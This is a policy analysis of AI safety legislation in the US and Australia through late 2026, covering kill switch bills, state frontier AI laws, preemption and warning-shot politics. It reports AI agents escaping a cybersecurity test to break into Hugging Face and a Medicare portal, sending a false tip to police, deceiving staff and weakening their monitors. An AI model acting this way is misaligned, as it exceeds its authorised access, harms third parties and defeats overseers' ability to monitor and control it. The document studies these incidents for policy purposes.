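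Members who took AGI seriously were still a small minority. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used a language model to score members' public statements in January 2026, found about 20 who took AGI seriously (less than 4% of Congress) and 151 who had said nothing substantial about AI (more than a quarter). According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, members at a private gathering a few months later raised concerns as varied as chatbots handling sensitive government data, fake pornography, energy use, and AI that might refuse to help soldiers kill.

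### Claude Mythos and the White House

In the first half of 2026, the executive branch reacted to AI events faster than Congress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made advanced AI a national-security problem for an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

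The administration also used compulsion. In the same month, the Commerce Department put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the order barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. OpenAI then delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks at the administration's request, although a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

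By mid-July the White House had set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. It was also considering a watchdog modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither measure needed a vote in Congress, so officials could act within weeks, but they could also change or abandon the measures just as fast.

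### A bill drafted before the breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own and had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Congress appeared to respond quickly. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, and House members introduced two more, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

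But all three bills had probably been in preparation already. Warner's was one of four technology bills he introduced that month, and their nearly consecutive numbers suggest a planned package. The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June. The posted text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies is likely to have known of the breach, as Virtualization & Cloud Review points out in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). So a count of frontier AI bills before and after the disclosure would mostly measure when members chose to file bills they had already prepared.

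Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* (2026) lists the triggers, which include a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, hides an ability from its monitors, resists shutdown, kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Fines would reach $2 million a day for having no switch and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

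The Next Web also says the OpenAI hack prompted the bill. The date on the draft makes that unlikely, though the hack clearly shaped how the sponsors presented the bill. June's export controls are a more likely cause. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models, and a clear shutdown power would fill that gap. The idea predates both events, since California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, in 2024.

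The sponsors' announcement also included endorsements from the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and two other groups, along with an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed means of shutdown. ControlAI called the bill "a great step" but said more work was needed on extinction risk. Legislators' staff could therefore see on the first day that the proposal had a bill text, a sponsor from each party, outside support and a favourable poll.

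However, the prepared text fitted the event badly. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover the breach that made it famous. The sponsors could fix this with an amendment, but the mismatch shows that when a proposal is ready in advance, people may attach it to the next event without checking that it would have helped.

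In August, Lieu used further disclosures of unauthorised hacking to argue that the bill had to pass that year. By late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hopes to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again, since House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

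### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after only four months, giving up his shares in the company to leave. Several current employees publicly agreed with his warning. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years." Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days.

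That is more than the 20 or so who took AGI seriously in January, but the two numbers measure different things. A member can call for action in a post on X without believing that AGI is close, and few members want to look indifferent during a week of alarming headlines. The proposals also varied widely. Lieu promoted his kill switch, Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, and Moran, Lieu's own co-sponsor, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

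Some actions that look like responses to Coxon began earlier. Bernie Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). California's governor signed two bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had passed them before it.

Talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune about an AI safety bill are better evidence of Coxon's influence. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, his resignation had largely motivated them. Thune was the Senate majority leader, so at least one Republican leader was not ignoring the subject. The same people thought the bill was the only realistic chance of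 passing safety legislation before the election, but it did not pass. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the bill "revived", so even here the senators may have been returning to older work.

When Coxon resigned, the House had four working days left before the election, and its leaders showed little interest in using them for AI legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and used the final week for a narrow bill on data centres. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed, would make state regulators consider whether large data centres should pay for the extra electricity costs they create (Mondaq, *Midterms & Tech Policy*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared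 Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte, who had helped write them, called the process "frustratingly slow".

Senators stayed a little longer. John Kennedy, a Republican, prepared his own kill switch bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their safety bill, as Solender (2026) describes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. By the Senate's last week before the election, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

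### Trump, from "hoax" to accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever demanded regulation that could bankrupt them. Five days later he announced an "AI Force" and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

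In October the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it should arrive around the beginning of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes.

Trump's language changed more than his policy did in those two weeks. His administration had asked for voluntary reviews in June and blocked two of Anthropic's models, months before he used the word "hoax". The accord continued the voluntary approach, with more detailed promises and more public commitment from the companies. An advocate could reasonably count that as progress, since a company that has promised outside audits will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impossible. But Trump can also cite those promises to argue that a law is unnecessary.

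About a week after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies that want to slow down together a reason to prefer a statute that allows it over a voluntary agreement.

### From the election to December, and Australia

AI companies disclosed more incidents during the campaign. Anthropic revealed in October that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the systems monitoring them. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from both companies about safety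 incidents. Warner and two other Democratic senators introduced another AI security bill that month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Most members of Congress were away campaigning, so their relative quiet doesn't show that they had grown used to such incidents.

After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its purposes is to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Lau and colleagues report that members will use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened and advise colleagues. This role may matter more than another bill, because the first account of an incident usually comes from the company responsible.

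AP found that by early December there was still no agreement on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final law. After two years of growing alarm, there were many bills but no federal statute on frontier AI safety.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI disclosed a second hack of an Australian government website on 2 October. The prime minister considered the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has a secure majority in the lower house, so it may find it easier than Congress to pass new laws in response, though it needs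 other parties' votes in the Senate. The three-month delay is a problem for anyone counting on warning shots, because politicians can't react to an incident until they know about it, and by then they have lost some of the time an earlier warning would have given them.

### What caused the change

Each event coincided with others that could explain part of the response.

| Event | Response in Congress | Also happening |
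|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Prominent hearing after five and a half months; Senate forums after nine | Rival chatbots; public warnings from AI scientists |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, first half of 2026 | A long discussion draft, probably begun earlier | War with Iran; a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Three frontier AI bills within three days of OpenAI's disclosure | June's export controls; a letter from more than 1,000 AI company employees |
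| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Dozens of members call for action; several new bills | More incidents; companies asking for regulation; anger at data centres; an election eight weeks away |

Coxon's resignation alone can't explain Congress's response in September. Hinton had left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, saying that safety had taken second place to products, but neither departure prompted a comparable response. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had already given versions of Coxon's warning. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* argues that people were already becoming more willing to say that AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon led many more to say so at once. The summer's incidents probably made his claims more believable, and it must have helped that his former colleagues publicly agreed with him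 and that the heads of leading companies soon called for a slowdown.

The incidents and the insiders seem to have influenced different legislators. In July the main sponsors were members who had worked on AI for years, such as Lieu, Obernolte and Warner. In September many more members joined. If this pattern is real, an incident gives specialists an example to use, and a human story spreads the concern to other members. But the pattern rests on only two events, and the first had already made members more receptive to the second.

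Companies had also changed their public position. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The email may have mattered as much as any warning to members who had worried about harming a successful industry, though OpenAI could still oppose the details of a particular bill.

The evidence that AI events changed votes is strongest for anger about data centres. The AI-related bill that the House passed in September was about electricity costs, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that also includes protections for ratepayers. Crowell & Moring report that voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Congress acted first on people's electricity costs, but these measures were also easier to pass because they placed no requirements on the companies'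 research.

Members had reason to speak about AI because of the election, which also gave them an excuse not to legislate. Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress. His party expected to control that Congress, so he had little to lose by waiting.

The influence of earlier advocacy is the hardest to detect, because it would show up as a quicker or better-informed reaction to something else. ControlAI and other groups could check their records for whether members they had briefed spoke or cosponsored legislation sooner after 8 September than similar members they had not briefed. Without random assignment, though, this comparison would probably overstate the briefings' effect.

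### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In American drug law, an alarming event did produce a strong statute. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly about high prices. His bill would have limited drug patents and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened it badly, and it seemed likely to achieve little.

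On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The Senate unanimously passed a strengthened bill on 23 August, the House soon did the same, and President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared. The law required companies to show that a new drug was effective and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a new drug if the agency did not object within a set time.

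Congress had a proposal ready to pass because Kefauver had held hearings for two and a half years. Its main new requirement concerned effectiveness, but thalidomide was a failure of safety. A 1938 law already required evidence of safety, which is how Kelsey was able to block the drug. As with the Kill Switch Act, legislators used a proposal they already had, though it only partly matched the event. Kefauver also lost his patent provisions, which were closest to his original purpose.

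In some ways, the comparison makes AI legislation look more likely to pass than it is. In 1962, photographs of injured children made the harm hard to dispute, few people doubted the cause by summer, and the president supported a law. There are no photographs of the damage at Hugging Face, and the Kill Switch Act has been in committee for more than four months.

Economists still argue about whether the 1962 law was good. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962, and had fallen in other countries too. Both sides could cite a before-and-after comparison, so the comparisons in this section should also be treated as limited evidence.

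### Preparing for the next warning shot

Wiblin concluded in November 2026 that the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation had done more than anything else to build support in Congress. He thinks that support is still too small to override a veto of rules strong enough to slow AI development, and that building enough will take another event at least as shocking. It might be a breach that interrupts services people use every day, or something far worse, such as a system nobody can fully shut down or a pandemic caused by AI.

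In the meantime, he wants Congress to use the usual ways around a veto, such as hearings and must-pass bills. But he argues that if the willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, many people should be preparing for that moment, above all by writing good legislation now, while they have time to think.

He expects the politics to be very different by then. Supporters of AI regulation have so far tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. After a bad enough incident, politicians may see interference as a benefit in itself. The typical legislator involved will know much less about AI than Lieu or Obernolte, and members will have to explain their solution to an angry public in a sentence or two. The short draft bill that Wasil wished he had brought to Washington would suit that moment better than a 200-page framework written for specialists.

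One objection is that the warning may never come. The first serious failure could be irreversible, or AI might turn out to be much safer than advocates fear, in which case the prepared bills would go unused with little harm. The first possibility is more troubling because the strategy needs a warning to work.

A warning could also come too late. Suppose Congress matched the unusually fast pace of 1962 and passed the Kill Switch Act 87 days after an incident. The bill gives the department another 90 days to write its rules, so the rules would arrive almost six months after the incident. Wiblin himself cites evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and six months is a long time on that timetable.

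People may explain the warning away. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that in the OpenAI case a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He is partly right, because OpenAI had asked the models to find exploits and had left safeguards off, but it had not directed them to break into Hugging Face.

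Others agreed that the breach mattered but drew the opposite lesson from it. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to contain the attack, and Nvidia and its partners cited this as proof that defenders need open AI tools, while many safety advocates want tighter limits on such models. People can use the same incident to argue for opposing policies, so advocates have to expect disputes over its meaning from the first day.

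The bad-law objection is harder to answer because Wiblin partly concedes it. Thierer doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an attack, and fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and do no more. Reason calls the bill a possible knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The draft's date counts against that description, though a bill can be hasty without being a reaction to anything. Critics cited by The Next Web worry more about who would control the switch. The Trump administration has fought Anthropic for much of the year and barred it from federal work, and a president could use a shutdown power against a company he dislikes. The bill lets companies appeal to the courts, but a developer whose model is offline for a month loses customers even if it wins.

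Drafting early partly addresses this. A calm committee is more likely than a frightened one to notice that a testing exemption excludes the incident everyone is talking about, or to put an expiry date on an emergency power. But members can still remove the careful parts before passing the bill, as they did with Kefauver's patent provisions.

An example with invented numbers shows the combined effect of these doubts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a warning shot comes in time and, if it does, a 50% chance that officials treat it as one. Suppose also that, if both happen, having a good text ready raises the chance of a good law from 20% to 40%. Preparation then adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of a good law. That would be well worth the salaries of a few lawyers, but most of the risk would remain. Advocates who accept roughly these numbers should prepare for the next warning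 shot and also keep asking for rules that could pass without one.

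## Bills won, lost and traded, from California to Congress

California passed a frontier AI law without a disaster prompting it, but this took two attempts, and the bill that succeeded left out most of the duties companies had fought hardest. New York's governor then asked for similar concessions. In Congress, the main concession on offer has been preemption, so advocates have had to decide how much state law they would give up in exchange for a federal law.

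### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and find votes for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model then on the market. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

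OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with risks to national security. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it.

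Anthropic offered its support only if Wiener changed the bill. In August 2024 he dropped a planned state agency, criminal penalties for false statements, and the attorney general's power to seek fines before a company had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large companies still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

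In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. So the threshold alone can't have decided the veto, though it matters less when the duties are lighter.

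| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Means of full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
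| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Wiener based SB 53 on a report by experts Newsom appointed after the veto, including Li. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European rules, and several trade associations remained opposed.

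The advocates gave up every duty that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it will usually comply with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued after a disaster that the plan itself was careless. In return, companies must now give the public and the state information that they used to share only voluntarily. This includes sending the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally.

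### New York follows California

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

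According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), legislators in California, New York and Michigan wrote bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety plans as an emerging consensus. Publishing these plans was the duty that companies found easiest to accept, since several already did so voluntarily.

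### Who gets to regulate

Companies subject to several state laws had more reason to want a single federal one. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee tried to satisfy the rule by making federal broadband grants conditional on a state's compliance with the moratorium, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

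Attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and child-safety groups objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Some of the 99 were supporters who knew they had lost, including Ted Cruz, its main champion, so the margin overstates the opposition.

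Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, a must-pass measure, but the provision divided their party and they dropped it in December for lack of support. On 11 December, Trump issued an executive order directing several federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

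People who agreed on little else joined the coalition against preemption. Six Democratic senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to cancel the order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that neither a president nor an agency can override state law. It repeated the argument in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's were already partly preempted (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

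Federal pressure may have changed state law without a federal statute. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI act in court, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. But Colorado's legislators had been backing away from the act since 2025, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change.

The effect is clearer in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia won a primary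 against a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him, though the result doesn't show that voters supported the bill. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### How state legislators voted

Preemption divides the parties less than consumer protection does. In June 2026, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed freeze on state AI laws. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Legislators of both parties may want to keep their own powers, even if they would use them differently.

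Their votes on actual rules look more partisan. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. They separated bills that protected consumers, such as by limiting the state's use of facial recognition, from bills that mainly promoted economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely to vote for the consumer bills, with the predicted chance falling from 99.8% to 84%. Conservative legislators of either party were also less likely to support them. Neither party nor ideology had a clear effect on votes for the economic development bills.

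Most Republicans still voted for the consumer bills, partly because leaders rarely schedule a final vote on a bill that will lose. The study can't show how many bills party opposition stopped earlier. It also ends before ChatGPT's release, and none of its examples concerns catastrophic risk. But party divisions grew faster on AI bills than on other subjects during the period, and by its last year AI votes were more partisan than average. A safety advocate in a Republican state might do better to present a bill as a security measure than as consumer protection, but the study did not test that.

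Of 181 AI bills that state legislators introduced between 2018 and 2022, 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt one when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators worried about seeming to promote a technology that destroys jobs. But inflation is the same for every state in a given year, so something else that happened that year could explain its apparent effect. If the result for unemployment holds, job losses from AI could make some legislatures slower to pass AI bills, though many of these early laws promoted AI instead of restricting it.

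### The FRONTIER Act and its price

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first serious federal bargain in their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal safety duties on the largest developers and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

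The federal duties were similar to the states' but not identical. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a reportable incident was broader because it did not require actual harm. But the state laws cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The draft left these out, so advocates worried about loss of control would have lost the reports they most wanted.

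Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Many Democrats attacked its preemption, as did the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it worse than no law.

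Trahan and Obernolte made some concessions. Seven weeks later they introduced the safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The new bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That change won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Trahan's office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also considered the bill unusually promising.

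Those three areas are the core of SB 53, RAISE and Fiefia's bill, so the narrower clause still covered most of what safety advocates had won in the states. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, which may have been separated from the rest when the sponsors split the package into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

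On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the bill itself, an approach Broadband Breakfast calls a federal floor. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally signed on to the new version. Democratic opponents of preemption had improved the text twice by refusing to accept it, and the second improvement may have lost the bill the support of its leading Republican.

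### Three stronger proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants outside experts to check companies' work and wants Utah and other states to be able to write their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

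Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main federal bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would set safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for harmful actions by their models that nobody intended. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research.

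Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. In October Schiff said that voluntary commitments can't work because competition penalises any company that takes more care than its rivals (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Requiring every company to get approval would remove much of that penalty within the United States, though not in competition with China. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would partly formalise the Trump administration's existing practice of asking companies to delay models.

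| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | How the government could stop one | What happens to stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary suspends development if catastrophic risk is imminent | Barred in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent organisations | A power to block dangerous models | They survive |
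| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It refuses approval for release | They survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary blocks release or issues an emergency order | They survive |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court | Barred for frontier AI |

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the president signed it on the day the new Congress convenes, most of its duties would not apply until July 2028. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but the sponsors could bring forward the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, since large developers already do both in California.

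Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, permanently prohibiting companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the sponsors see the ban as a priority for Congress and for Democratic presidential candidates.

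The definition would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms most people at some kinds of mathematics and fails at much ordinary office work, so companies could argue for years about whether a model matches human performance. An ability to dominate humans is closer to what advocates fear, but it is difficult and perhaps dangerous to test for. A regulator would need warning signs that appear earlier, such as AI doing research on its own successors. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth and its oversight requirement would apply at that stage, and a company could comply with them before anyone agreed on what superintelligence is.

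### Minimum terms, and Anthropic's draft

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on their own AI bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. Two days after Stan's report, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders setting out the least they would accept.

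The letter, published by ARI (2026), has three main terms: the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards; independent audits must be compulsory; and federal law must leave states free to go further. The signatories include all three sponsors of SB 1047, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports, and Alex Bores, whose own bill Hochul had weakened. They call whistleblowers and chatbots for children important issues but leave them out of the minimum terms, which probably made those terms easier to agree on.

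The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act come closest to these terms. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act protects state laws and includes outside evaluation, but Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in it. The July version also failed to meet the term on state laws. Public Knowledge signed the letter and has backed the July version, so at least one signatory seems to treat the minimum as a bargaining position. That is normal in a negotiation, but it gives legislators reason to think they may not have to meet every term.

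A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The company had endorsed SB 53 and called for a slowdown, so advocates expected more of it than of its rivals. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would assess each developer, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

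Fathom, which promotes independent verification, thinks competition among auditors can work if they are accountable for real-world results (Capitol Releases). The disagreement is mostly about who pays auditors and who can dismiss them. If the developer chooses the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's record, Bullock is probably right. The FRONTIER Act's licences would give the government some control over the auditing market.

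Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to court to stop a dangerous model and prove its case to a judge who would not defer to it. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also prevented states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk and gave the department no power to set or update standards. With state laws gone, any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

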